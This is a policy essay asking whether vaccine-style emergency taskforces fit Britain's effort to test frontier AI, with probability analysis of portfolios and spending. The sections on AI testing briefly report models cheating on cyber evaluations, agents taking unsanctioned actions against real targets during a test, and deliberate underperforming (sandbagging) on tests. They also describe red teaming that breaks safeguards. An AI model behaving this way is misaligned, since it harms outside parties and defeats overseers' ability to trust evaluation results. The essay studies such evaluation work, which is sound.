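# Whether Emergency Taskforces Suit Building Government Capacity to Evaluate Frontier AI

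## Vaccine taskforces and government AI testing: the background

A mission taskforce is a temporary government unit with one goal, its own budget, experts from outside the civil service and direct access to final decision-makers. In the spring of 2020, Britain set up the Vaccine Taskforce and the United States set up Operation Warp Speed to obtain COVID-19 vaccines. Both countries had a vaccine in use before the end of that year, although a new vaccine normally takes about ten years to reach the market. In 2023 the British government borrowed the design to build a team of scientists who could test frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. That team has since become a permanent organisation, the AI Security Institute (AISI). In July 2026 ministers cited the vaccine unit again when they launched a second taskforce for AI.

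### What counts as a taskforce

"Taskforce" is a loose term. Hannah Keenan's *A collaborative taskforce can help a government deliver its priorities* (2026), written for the Institute for Government, a London think tank, describes the usual British version as a group of officials at the centre of government, under a senior minister, with limited time to coordinate work that no single department owns. The label does not necessarily bring formal powers. The vaccine units were much stronger, with billions to spend and staff from industry. In *Learnings from the vaccines taskforce*, Carroll, Van Tam and colleagues (2024) stress that a taskforce has a few specific goals and a limited period to reach them, and they think "task and finish force" would be a more accurate name. Three of the five authors worked in or advised the Vaccine Taskforce, so they know the model from the inside and presumably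 have some stake in its reputation.

Most public bodies are meant to be permanent. A department, such as the Department of Health and Social Care, pursues many aims across a whole field of policy, under a minister who answers to Parliament for it. An agency provides a continuing service, such as the UK Health Security Agency's work to protect the public against infectious disease. A regulator has legal power over what others may do. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), a regulator despite its name, decides whether a company may sell a medicine in Britain.

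A taskforce has no legal power of that kind and no lasting claim on staff or money, but it is exempt from ordinary procedure. The British government promised new taskforces early in 2026, and Keenan, in *Government taskforces are not a long-term solution*, listed the freedoms they would have: more flexible hiring, fewer approvals, quicker procurement and a direct line to the prime minister's office. Keenan also noted that officials bought protective equipment outside the normal systems during the pandemic, and that a scandal followed.

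### The two vaccine programmes

Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, established the Vaccine Taskforce inside the business department in April 2020. In May the prime minister, Boris Johnson, appointed Kate Bingham, a life-sciences investor, as its first chair. She reported directly to him and served for six months. The taskforce worked mainly towards the first of the three objectives given in its end-of-year report, *Achievements and Future Strategy* (UK Vaccine Taskforce, 2020): to secure promising vaccines for the British population as quickly as possible, to provide for their distribution abroad, and to prepare the country's vaccine industry for future pandemics.

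The Vaccine Taskforce was less independent than its reputation might suggest. According to the UK government's *A review of the Vaccine Taskforce* (2023), a steering group of outside experts and senior officials made recommendations, but a panel of four ministers took all the key spending decisions. The process was unusually fast. The Treasury agreed a £5.2 billion programme in July 2020, and by mid-November the taskforce had signed preliminary terms for seven vaccines. It wanted a range of vaccines because its specialists gave any single candidate only a 5 to 10% chance of proving safe and effective.

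Carroll and colleagues count about 180 people working at the UK's Vaccine Taskforce when the first vaccine arrived, and almost 250 at its peak. The MHRA, not the taskforce, judged whether the vaccines were safe and effective, and the health department ran the vaccination campaign. The MHRA approved the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December 2020. Six days later, a patient in Britain became the first person in the world to receive an approved COVID-19 vaccine outside a clinical trial. The taskforce closed in September 2022, and the UK Health Security Agency took over vaccine supply the following month as a permanent function. A separate government office took over the manufacturing work.

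The American programme, Operation Warp Speed, had a more exact target. Its goal was 300 million doses of safe and effective vaccine, with the first doses available by January 2021, according to *Explaining Operation Warp Speed* by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The federal government announced the programme on 15 May 2020 as a joint effort of HHS and the Department of Defense, according to *The Players*, a guide by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The programme ran the usual stages of development side by side, so factories began production while trials were still under way. HHS wrote that this raised "the financial risk, but not the product risk". If a vaccine failed its trial, the government would lose money, but no patient would receive the product.

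The two departments signed agreements with six vaccine companies, and the US Food and Drug Administration authorised the first two vaccines in December 2020. The first doses therefore came on time, but GAO reported in February 2021 that the programme had not yet met its production goal. By that September the government had acquired more than 673 million doses, according to GAO's *HHS and DOD Transitioned Vaccine Responsibilities to HHS* (2022). Officials had dropped the name Operation Warp Speed in January 2021, and they dissolved the partnership by the end of the year, leaving the remaining work to HHS. GAO was not convinced that HHS was ready to take over. The department had assessed its workforce needs but had no strategy for meeting them.

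### What testing a frontier model involves

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. An evaluation body is a government organisation whose main work is running such tests on frontier models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is one of the largest. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Other countries with similar institutes include Australia, Canada, France, India, Japan and Singapore. Much of what follows comes from AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024), a detailed account of the method by practitioners.

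To test a model, evaluators need permission from the company that trained it, because the company owns it. Their findings are most useful if they get access before release, while the company can still change the product. This is called pre-deployment access, and its depth varies. Testers may get only the interface that customers use, or a version without some of its safeguards, or (rarely) a view of the model's internal workings.

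To design the tasks, testers start from a harm that worries them, such as an attack on a power grid or a novice making a biological weapon, and work back to the skills the model would have to supply. Questions that test whether a model would help a novice should read like a novice's. AISI's cheapest tests are banks of questions, which a second AI model marks using a scoring guide written by experts. Its agent tests give the model software tools and a goal that takes many steps to reach. One common format is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system, which makes success easy to verify. For red teaming, AISI pays specialists to try to draw dangerous help out of the model or get round its safeguards. The slowest method is the uplift study, in which people attempt a task with the model's help and researchers compare the results with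 what people manage using existing tools such as internet search.

A low score means little unless the testers have tried hard to get a high one. Evaluators call this effort elicitation, and *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025), from the AI Security Institute (AISI), treats it as essential to avoid underestimating a model. Testers reword their prompts, adjust the model's settings, train it further on similar problems, break its safeguards, or wrap it in software that lets it search the web and try again. If they tune the model on the same tasks they later use to score it, the score comes out too high, so AISI keeps the two sets of tasks separate. In 2024 AISI admitted that it had a long way to go before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a determined user might. This was still difficult in 2026, when AISI reported that a model's measured ability changes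 when testers let it use more computing power, and that models cheated in all of the institute's cyber capability evaluations.

Test scores also need a baseline, and a common choice is the performance of skilled people. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes recent work by the AI Security Institute (AISI) in which models from Anthropic and OpenAI completed a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than the roughly 20 hours a skilled human hacker would need. Such comparisons depend on how long testers give the human participants, whether they allow them to use the internet and whether they give them a reason to try hard. Participants who make little effort will make the model look better than it should. Results also go out of date quickly. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), models completed apprentice-level cyber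 tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10% of the time in early 2024.

An evaluation ends with a report for the developer, the government and sometimes the public. In 2024 AISI described a pilot tiered system in which a quick automated round, including checking and reporting, would take one or two weeks, and surprising results would trigger manual work that could take several more weeks. AISI can publish faster than that, as it did in April 2026, when it released its findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced the model. techUK (2024), the trade association for Britain's technology industry, told its members that AISI is not a regulator and that developers decide whether to release their systems. AISI itself considered the science too immature to certify any system as safe.

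Evaluating frontier AI takes staff, computing power, secure facilities and access to the model. The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, some of them from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Below the senior leadership, it pays up to £145,000 a year, a small fraction of what leading AI companies have offered some of the same people. It needs computing power because agent tests are long and testers repeat them many times. The need for secure facilities became clear in 2026, when the institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It has since changed the security of its test environment. Britain has put £360 million into the institute, according to The New York Times. A government can pay for staff, computers and secure facilities, but it gets the model only if the developer agrees.

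### From the vaccine unit to the AI taskforces

In April 2023 the British government committed an initial £100 million to a Foundation Model Taskforce, and on 18 June it named Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair. The unit became the Frontier AI Taskforce that September. In November the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced its successor, the AI Safety Institute, at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park. The institute was renamed the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. On 24 July 2026 a later prime minister, Andy Burnham, launched the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, chaired by Vallance, the founder of the Vaccine Taskforce. In the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), ministers cited the Vaccine Taskforce as proof of what an empowered unit with a clear line to the prime minister can achieve. The new taskforce directs AI strategy and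 the use of AI in public services. It is separate from the AI Security Institute, but the institute's vice-chair, Jade Leung, is also the taskforce's security adviser, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

The borrowing was most explicit in June 2023, when ministers described the new unit in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* (2023) as "modelled on the success of the Vaccine Taskforce", with the same "agility and delegated authority". Hogarth would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, as Bingham had reported to Johnson, and would sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models. AI companies had committed to give the unit "early or priority access" to their models.

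Some of the design carried over quickly. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce called itself "a start-up inside government". Hogarth wrote there that when he arrived, the technology department had roughly 1,500 civil servants but only one frontier AI researcher, who had three years' experience in the field. Eleven weeks later, the team had more than 50 years of combined experience. That is a crude measure, as the report partly acknowledges, but the hiring was fast by civil service standards. However, the June announcement included no target comparable to Warp Speed's 300 million doses. The nearest thing to a deadline was the summit that autumn, and work on the risks of a technology that its makers keep improving has no obvious end.

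Bingham herself asked, in a 2021 lecture reprinted by ConservativeHome, whether the lessons of "wartime" could help a "peacetime" government. In 2020 the vaccine units had a great deal of money to spend, and the companies wanted to sell to them. Clinical trials could show whether a product worked, a regulator with legal powers could judge the results, and an ordinary agency could take over supply after the emergency. An AI evaluation body buys no product from the companies it tests, cannot make them cooperate, and has to start again with every new model. Anyone relying on the vaccine precedent therefore needs to establish which parts of its design depended on conditions that AI testing lacks.

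## Backing several vaccines at once, and what the tactic does for AI testing

Both vaccine units bought a portfolio of vaccines, so that the effort could succeed even if most of them failed. In the spring of 2020 nobody knew which vaccine would work, or whether any would. In the UK Vaccine Taskforce's end-of-year report that December, Kate Bingham pointed out that years of effort had produced no vaccine for AIDS.

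### From 190 candidates to seven

*Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines* (2020), by Britain's National Audit Office, describes how officials chose which vaccines to back. In April 2020 the business department counted about 190 vaccines in development worldwide. It first ruled out those that could not begin clinical trials that year, leaving about 50. It then narrowed the list to 23 by considering what sort of immune response each vaccine would probably produce and whether the company could deliver what it promised. The taskforce began due diligence on 12 of these, examining the trial data and the plans for manufacturing at scale. It opened negotiations with six companies, kept talking to others, and eventually made seven deals.

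The process was less systematic than those shrinking numbers make it look. Officials assessed each vaccine in words, without a common score, and the auditors thought this made the choices harder to compare. The officials replied that ministers made decisions as information arrived. Some companies were slow to send data and a few never answered, so the list presumably reflected responsiveness as well as scientific merit. Seven was not a target either. The June business case planned for 12 vaccines with an option on two more, and in November the department cut the plan to nine.

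The seven vaccines were of four types. An mRNA vaccine carries genetic instructions that the body's cells use to make a piece of the virus. A viral vector vaccine delivers similar instructions inside a harmless virus. A protein vaccine contains the piece itself, plus an ingredient that strengthens the immune response. An inactivated vaccine contains the whole virus, killed. The taskforce expected the first two types to arrive sooner and valued the other two for their longer safety record. It gave Pfizer-BioNTech priority over Moderna because Moderna's doses might reach Britain up to four months later. The table draws on the taskforce's report and the UK government's later review.

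| Vaccine | Type | MHRA approval | What Britain did with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer-BioNTech | mRNA | December 2020 | Used it from December 2020 |
| Oxford-AstraZeneca | Viral vector | December 2020 | Used it from January 2021 |
| Moderna | mRNA | January 2021 | Used it from April 2021 |
| Janssen | Viral vector | May 2021 | Gave its doses away |
| Novavax | Protein | February 2022 | Cut the order; used it from September 2022 |
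| Valneva | Inactivated virus | April 2022 | Had cancelled the contract in September 2021 |
| Sanofi-GSK | Protein | December 2022 | Had cut the order from 60 million doses to 7.5 million |

Operation Warp Speed chose nearly the same vaccines. All six of its companies were among Britain's seven suppliers. Two made mRNA vaccines, two made viral vector vaccines and two made protein vaccines. Unlike Britain, the United States did not back an inactivated vaccine. Backing two companies per technology meant that if one failed, the government would still have the other, and if a whole technology failed, it would still have the other two. The United States signed with AstraZeneca three days after Britain and with Pfizer two days after, but with Moderna about three months before. Since two governments with separate advisers picked the same firms, there were probably few credible early candidates.

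### The odds of at least one success

Write *p* for the chance that any one vaccine works and *n* for the number of vaccines. If each succeeds or fails independently of the rest, all of them fail with probability (1−p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1−p)^n

Using the taskforce's figure of a 5% to 10% chance of success per vaccine, the formula gives seven vaccines about a 30% to 52% chance of at least one success. For the 12 vaccines the department first planned to buy, the chance is 46% to 72%. The department's own estimate in June 2020, which also allowed for delivery on schedule and deployment, was 26% to 77%. The formula gives 26% for six vaccines at 5% each and 77% for 14 vaccines at 10% each, so officials may well have used the same arithmetic.

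The MHRA eventually approved all seven. If each had an independent 10% chance, the probability of that was 1 in 10 million. It may be fairer to count only the four approved within 18 months, the outer limit of the department's timetable, but the probability of four or more successes was still only 1 in 370. Either the estimates were too low or the vaccines did not succeed independently, and probably both.

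The estimates were low because the 10% figure described an average early candidate's chance of getting from laboratory and animal work to proof of safety and effectiveness. By the time the government signed its deals, several of its choices had already started human trials, and all had passed a screening meant to remove weak candidates, so the figure was too low for them.

The vaccines' chances of success were also linked. Six of the seven trained the immune system on the spike protein, which the coronavirus uses to enter cells, and the seventh, Valneva's, used the whole virus, including the spike. The spike turned out to be a good target, which helped every developer, but most of the portfolio would have failed together if it had been a bad one.

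Suppose the vaccines' shared target has a 20% chance of being good. If it is good, each vaccine has a 50% chance of working; if it is bad, none works. Each vaccine still has a 10% chance overall, as before. But the chance that at least one of seven succeeds falls from 52% to just under 20%, and buying 70 vaccines would hardly raise it. The chance that all seven succeed rises from one in ten million to one in 640. Correlation makes total failure and total success both more likely, but a buyer who needs only one success is hurt much more by the first than helped by the second.

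The formula therefore overstates a portfolio's protection when its vaccines can fail for the same reason. Britain's mix of four vaccine types guarded against the failure of one technology, but much less against a poor choice of target. A vaccine with a good target could also fail. In February 2021 the government announced a preliminary deal for 50 million doses with CureVac, whose mRNA vaccine also targeted the spike protein. CureVac withdrew the vaccine from the approval process later that year after seeing its trial results. One pandemic is too little evidence to show how much of the portfolio's success came from good selection and how much from luck with the target.

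### Why the bets were worth placing

Spending £5.2 billion for a 30% chance of success was a good investment because a single working vaccine was so valuable. The taskforce cited an official forecast that implied the pandemic was costing Britain £20.8 billion a month in lost output, so the programme cost about as much as a week of the pandemic. At those odds, it would break even if a working vaccine shortened the slump by about 25 days. This calculation slightly overstates the return, since vaccination restores an economy gradually and some of the recovery would have come anyway, but the margin is wide.

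Each additional vaccine adds less than the one before, because a seventh matters only if the other six fail. If each has a 5% chance of success, the seventh adds 3.7 percentage points to the chance of at least one success. The department budgeted an average of £294 million per vaccine, so the seventh was worth buying if a success was worth more than £8 billion. The department estimated the benefits at between £11 billion and £231 billion. The seven deals actually averaged about £530 million each, which raises the threshold to roughly £14 billion, above the bottom of that range. This calculation overstates the loss from a failure, since the government paid only part of the price up front, but it suggests that the last few purchases were worthwhile only if the benefits exceeded the department's lowest estimate.

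Economists including Michael Kremer and Susan Athey made a similar argument in 2020, urging governments to pay for capacity for many candidates before any had proved effective. Additional successes had some value too, giving Britain more doses sooner, a choice of vaccines for the booster campaigns and a surplus to give away. Yet three vaccines supplied nearly all the doses given in Britain before the taskforce closed. The other vaccines were insurance, and the government could write most of them off without regret because the first two had already succeeded.

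### Why catching every hazard is harder

Suppose a new AI model can help a novice make a biological weapon and can also break into company networks. Testers who find only the hacking ability have not done half the job, because the developer may fix that problem and release a model that can still help make the weapon.

Vaccine programmes that backed several candidates needed at least one to succeed, whereas AI testers need to catch every hazard. If testers catch each of *n* independent hazards with probability *p*, they catch all of them with probability *p^n*. For example, if a hypothetical model has a serious hazard in each of seven risk areas and testers have an 80% chance of catching each one, they will catch all seven only 21% of the time. Seven independent vaccines with the same 80% chance each would have produced at least one success 99.999% of the time. To have an 80% chance of catching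 all seven hazards, the testers would need to catch each one about 97% of the time.

The taskforce also chose the *n* in its formula, the number of vaccines to buy, and every purchase improved its odds. In the testing formula, *n* is the number of ways a model can be dangerous, which testers do not choose and cannot reduce by testing for fewer hazards.

Correlation also has a different effect in AI testing. If the seven tests succeed or fail together, the chance of catching every hazard rises from 21% to 80%, but the chance of catching none rises from almost zero to 20%. An evaluation body might still reasonably prefer independent tests, because finding one hazard is often enough to make a developer delay a release and look harder.

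Real models are unlikely to be dangerous in all seven areas at once, and some hazards are graver than others. If a model has only two of them, the same testers catch both 64% of the time. Developers run their own tests too. Even so, testing still has to cover every hazard, as AISI recognises in its own work. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025) lists cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people as separate areas of testing. When UK AISI advertised for new tests in November 2024, it wanted a fuller set to assure it of "covering all possible risks". No set of tests can quite give that assurance, because nobody knows all the risks.

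AISI's tests have since shown that a hazard can appear outside the area being tested. As of December 2025, no model in the institute's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In July 2026, models took unsanctioned actions against real targets in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber skills test, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*.

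### Where a portfolio does help

The vaccine arithmetic still applies to repeated tests for a single hazard, because seeing a model do something dangerous once is enough to establish that it can. In that challenge, the behaviour appeared in about 8% of runs, so a tester who ran it once would probably have missed it. If the runs were independent, ten would have had about a 57% chance of catching it at least once, and 30 about a 92% chance.

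The same holds for different methods aimed at one hazard. In the seven-area example, suppose testers use two independent methods in each area, each with an 80% chance of catching the hazard. The chance of catching all seven hazards rises from 21% to 75%, and a third such method in each area raises it to about 95%. An evaluation body can therefore use a portfolio of methods within each risk area, provided it covers all the areas first.

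Independence is hard to arrange, however. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 records of agent tests, which found refusals and faults in tool use. If a software fault stops a model from finishing a task, the model looks less capable than it is, and every test built on the same software may err in the same direction. A model that deliberately underperforms (known as sandbagging) could also defeat several tests at once. AISI has compared ten methods for detecting sandbagging in a single exercise, which is a sensible use of competing bets because one reliable method would be valuable across all its work.

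More methods also bring more false alarms. If each of 14 tests wrongly reports a danger 5% of the time, a safe model has about a 51% chance of triggering at least one. Investigating a false alarm takes staff and time, which are scarce in the weeks before a release.

The portfolio approach suits open searches for bad behaviour particularly well. The AI safety group Palisade Research offered prizes for clear, reproducible examples of AI agents pursuing goals that their users did not intend. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) reports 295 submissions and nine awards, a success rate of about 3%, which is below even the pessimistic estimate for a vaccine. The low rate did little harm because each of the nine stands on its own as an example. The results give no information about behaviours that no entrant thought to look for.

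AISI used a similar design in November 2024, when it advertised for outsiders to build tests of whether AI agents could act autonomously in dangerous ways, such as copying themselves across the internet. It gave applicants with promising designs £2,000 for computing. It would usually pay £3,000 to £15,000 for a finished test that met its criteria, so most of the money went only to work that succeeded.

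Research grants are the closest match to the vaccine portfolio, because one good method can be useful to every developer and evaluator. AISI has run three main programmes:

- The systemic safety grants, described in UK AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience*, went to 20 projects in April 2025, each receiving up to £200,000. More than 300 teams had applied. The subjects ranged from AI in high-hazard industries to the way AI agents compete or collude in games.
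- The Challenge Fund opened in March 2025 with £5 million, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. It offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project for work on misuse, safeguards and related problems.
- The Alignment Project funds research on making AI systems do what people intend. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications, from which the institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60 in February 2026.

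The Alignment Project funded very different approaches. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives to controlling AI, while Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are trying to make the outcome of training more predictable. These projects rest on different assumptions, so the failure of one would be little evidence that the others will fail. They are arguably better diversified than the vaccine portfolio, whose candidates all shared one target. OpenAI gave the project £5.6 million, and in the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the company's vice-president of research similarly called for independent teams to test different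 approaches.

Total funding for the Alignment Project reached £27 million, which is less than a tenth of what the business department budgeted for one vaccine but large for AI alignment. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared the initial sum with the roughly $12 million spent the year before on technical alignment and oversight projects by Open Philanthropy, the field's biggest philanthropic funder and Transformer's own main backer.

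The public record so far mostly covers who won the money, rather than results. AISI expected the 20 systemic safety projects to produce their findings within a year of April 2025. Its publications list, *Updates on AISI's work*, runs to late October 2026 and has no entry on what those grants or the 2024 bounty produced, although individual teams may have published elsewhere. The Alignment Project's grants are too recent to judge. In February 2026 ministers promised a second round that summer, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. The publications list does include results from smaller collaborations. AISI paid the research group Epoch AI to explore what AI researchers expect from the automation of their own work, and a study with the security company Irregular supplied some of the evidence that extra computing power raises cyber scores.

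AISI has used outside organisations since it began as the Frontier AI Taskforce. The taskforce had 11 partners by October 2023, according to *Frontier AI Taskforce* (Hogarth, 2023). techUK's *First Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* lists the first nine as ARC Evals, Advai, the Centre for AI Safety, the Collective Intelligence Project, Faculty, Gryphon Scientific, RAND, Redwood Research and Trail of Bits. Apollo Research and OpenMined joined later (techUK, 2024).

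The eleven partners' work covered biosecurity, cyber security and deceptive behaviour, and several partners were specialists. Trail of Bits is a cyber security company, and Gryphon Scientific advised on biological risks. If the only partner working on a hazard does poor work, the other ten do not make up for it. Specialists widen coverage, which a tester needs, but they spread risk as a portfolio of vaccines does only where two or more examine the same hazard.

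AISI has come closer to that in its joint evaluations with its American counterpart. The two bodies tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, and the cyber skills of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026. A second team can catch the first team's mistakes, but is much less likely to if both use the same tasks, the same software and the same limited access to the model.

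## Spending quickly and accepting losses

The Vaccine Taskforce wanted to order vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked, and before other governments bought up the supply. Ministers and officials outside the taskforce had to approve each deal, and they changed their procedures so that they could do it in days.

### One deal from proposal to signature

For Britain's order of 40 million doses of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, for example, the taskforce did the due diligence, and dealmakers from elsewhere in government then led the negotiations. The government and the companies agreed outline terms on 20 July 2020. The taskforce's steering group made recommendations to ministers. According to the UK government's review, its members were the chair, six senior officials and advisers on science, manufacturing and public health.

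The business department's investment committee examined the business case for each vaccine contract and advised whether to proceed. The panel of four ministers, from the business department, the health department, the Treasury and the Cabinet Office, made the final decision. They considered each proposal together instead of passing it from one department to the next. By 8 December the panel had met six times and approved every vaccine contract, according to the National Audit Office. The business department signed the Pfizer contract in October.

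The money came from the taskforce's £5.2 billion programme. The business case, which the department submitted to the Treasury in June, covered vaccines, British factories, clinical trials and the taskforce's own staff, so officials did not need to find a new budget for each deal. The government's review dates the Treasury's approval to July, but the auditors date it to September. If the auditors are right, the department signed its first contract, with AstraZeneca, before the Treasury had approved the whole programme.

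The table uses the auditors' figures to compare the department's ordinary process with the one it used for the taskforce.

| Check | Ordinary process | Vaccine Taskforce |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the investment committee to decide | Four weeks | Seven to nine days |
| Investment the department could approve without the Treasury | Up to £70 million | Up to £150 million |
| Commercial deal it could approve without the Cabinet Office | Up to £10 million | Up to £50 million |
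| Full business case | Required | Required |
| Accounting officer's assessment | Required | Required |

An accounting officer is the senior official, usually the head of a department, who answers personally to Parliament for how their organisation spends money. If they consider a proposal improper or poor value, they can refuse to go ahead unless a minister directs them to in writing. The head of NHS England sought such a direction in December 2021 before paying private hospitals £75 million to £90 million a month to stay on standby, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2022).

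Britain therefore shortened the checks on vaccine spending but kept most of them. In *Boardman Review of Government Procurement in the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021), the corporate lawyer Nigel Boardman recommended the same for future crises, with higher spending limits and tighter timetables but no suspension of controls. The paperwork was less orderly than the table implies. The official responsible for the taskforce's performance started in June 2020, but the department did not settle what the job involved until November, after it had signed at least four contracts.

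The faster committee saved about three weeks per deal, which mattered because vaccines were scarce and countries that ordered early generally received doses early. But the European Union signed with Pfizer almost four months after Britain agreed its outline terms, so quicker approvals can explain only part of Britain's lead.

### Contracts that put public money at risk

Public bodies normally have to advertise large contracts and let suppliers compete. Regulation 32 of the Public Contracts Regulations 2015 let them award contracts without competition in cases of extreme urgency that they could not have foreseen. Boardman found that all five pandemic programmes he examined, including vaccines, used the emergency rules extensively. The European Commission tried competition, but abandoned its first joint pandemic tender, in March 2020, because it received no acceptable bids.

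A competition would have been a poor way to buy vaccines in any case, because any one of them might have been the only one that worked. So the taskforce negotiated a separate deal with each developer. By 8 December 2020 the department had signed five contracts, for 267 million doses at an expected cost of £2.9 billion.

It agreed to pay £914 million of that, nearly a third, before the regulator had approved any of the vaccines. The companies used the money to start manufacturing and to support clinical trials. If a vaccine won approval, the advance counted towards the price. If it failed, one contract promised a full refund, two allowed the government to recover part of the money, and two allowed no refund. In return, four of the five contracts gave Britain some form of priority access to doses, but none gave it rights to the underlying inventions.

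The government also took on some of the companies' legal risk. Many companies asked it to indemnify them, or cover their costs, against all claims by people harmed by a vaccine. Ministers refused, but agreed to indemnify them in specified circumstances, and four of the five contracts set no limit on what the government might have to pay. In March 2022 the taskforce's director general, Madelaine McTernan, would discuss estimates of the potential cost with MPs only in private. The committee's chair noted that claims could continue for decades, so the final cost of the vaccine programme is not yet known.

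### The American contracts

Operation Warp Speed relied heavily on "other transaction agreements", which Congress allows certain federal agencies to sign for research, prototypes and sometimes the production that follows. They are legally distinct from ordinary procurement contracts, and most of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rule book for federal purchasing, does not apply. Officials can therefore negotiate terms that the rule book would otherwise fix, such as accounting standards and rights to inventions. This helps attract companies that would rather not accept the government's usual terms.

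A flexible contract can still leave some of the risk with the supplier. In July 2020 the American government agreed to buy 100 million doses of Pfizer's vaccine for $1.95 billion, but it would pay only after the regulator had authorised the vaccine and Pfizer had delivered it. Pfizer could afford to finance its own development and factories, while smaller developers such as Novavax needed public money much earlier.

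GAO has long warned that other transaction agreements can reduce accountability and transparency. In a 2021 review of pandemic contracting, it found that HHS had recorded these agreements as ordinary procurement contracts, which made it harder to see how much the department was spending through them. HHS could have recorded them correctly without losing any of the flexibility they offer.

### What the unneeded bets cost

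Spending at risk means paying for something before knowing whether the product works, and some of Britain's largest losses of this kind were on buildings. The taskforce put £127.3 million into a manufacturing centre at Braintree in Essex, which never had to make a COVID-19 vaccine. The government spent £141 million to expand and speed up the Vaccines Manufacturing and Innovation Centre in Oxfordshire, and the taskforce gave £26.5 million to a site in Darlington for making RNA vaccines. The taskforce had planned for all three to supply vaccines during the pandemic, but overseas factories and an existing Oxford Biomedica plant, where it had paid for extra equipment, met the demand.

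The three sites cost about £295 million in total, but the loss was smaller than that. Braintree became a centre for cell and gene therapy, Darlington still works on RNA, and the Oxfordshire centre's board sold it to a manufacturer, Catalent, in 2022. Still, the Oxfordshire project was poor value even given what officials knew at the time. In May 2020 the government announced £93 million to finish and expand the centre, aiming to open it a year early. By August officials knew the money would bring full operation forward by only two or three months, but in March 2021 the government added another £48 million.

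The vaccines also cost more than planned. The average price per dose across all of Britain's agreements rose from £10.22 in December 2020 to £15.02 in October 2021, according to the National Audit Office's *The rollout of the COVID-19 vaccination programme in England* (2022). The price rose mainly because Britain had bought more of the expensive vaccines, and the auditors did not treat the increase as a failure. England wasted about 4% of its supply, compared with the 15% to 20% it had planned for, although it had to write off 1.9 million AstraZeneca doses after medical advisers recommended other vaccines for people under 40.

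The risk of buying too much vaccine grew later. In March 2022 McTernan told MPs how much was in stock and on order. One MP put the total at 287 million doses, though McTernan's figures add up to about 200 million. The auditors had estimated that another booster for every adult would take about 50 million. McTernan replied that the orders covered two years and that having too much vaccine was better than having too little.

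Boardman took a similar view of losses across the pandemic programmes, comparing a reasonable level of waste to an insurance payment. The auditors concluded that the vaccine programme had given value for money up to October 2021. Both judgements came after the main bet had succeeded. At the same hearing Shona Dunn, a senior health official, conceded that if some of the early bets had failed, "we might be having quite a different conversation". A fairer test is whether the spending made sense in the summer of 2020. For most of the vaccines it did, because the pandemic was costing Britain billions of pounds a week. The second payment for the Oxfordshire centre is much harder to defend on those grounds.

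### What an AI evaluation body buys

An evaluation body's purchases are far smaller and more varied than a vaccine programme's:

- **Computing power.** Britain has a public supercomputer for AI, Isambard-AI, which opened at the University of Bristol in July 2025. It is most useful for AISI's own research and for models that anyone can download. Most leading models run only on computers that their developers own or rent, so to test them an evaluation body needs an allowance from the developer or has to pay for use.
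- **Secure premises and networks.** Besides containing the AI agents under test, these have to protect dangerous findings and developers' trade secrets.
- **Specialist contractors.** These include people who try to break a model's safeguards, engineers who build mock corporate networks to attack, and biologists who can judge whether a model's advice would work.
- **Human baselines.** Ten skilled hackers working for 20 hours each, at an assumed £100 an hour, would cost £20,000. Finding ten who are good enough, trustworthy and free that month is probably harder than paying them.

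AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), sets its budget. The department gave the institute £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year after that, through 2029/30, enough "to maintain current operations" (DSIT, 2025). With inflation at 2%, the 2029/30 budget would be worth about £55 million in 2025/26 prices. AI companies were growing quickly at the time, so a flat budget meant the institute would fall further behind the firms it tests.

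The government changed course a year later. In October 2026 it promised AISI an additional £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, as part of the package in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). This adds 50% to the £240 million planned for the four years to 2029/30. The total, £360 million, matches the figure The New York Times gives for Britain's investment in the institute, so much of that investment may still be unspent.

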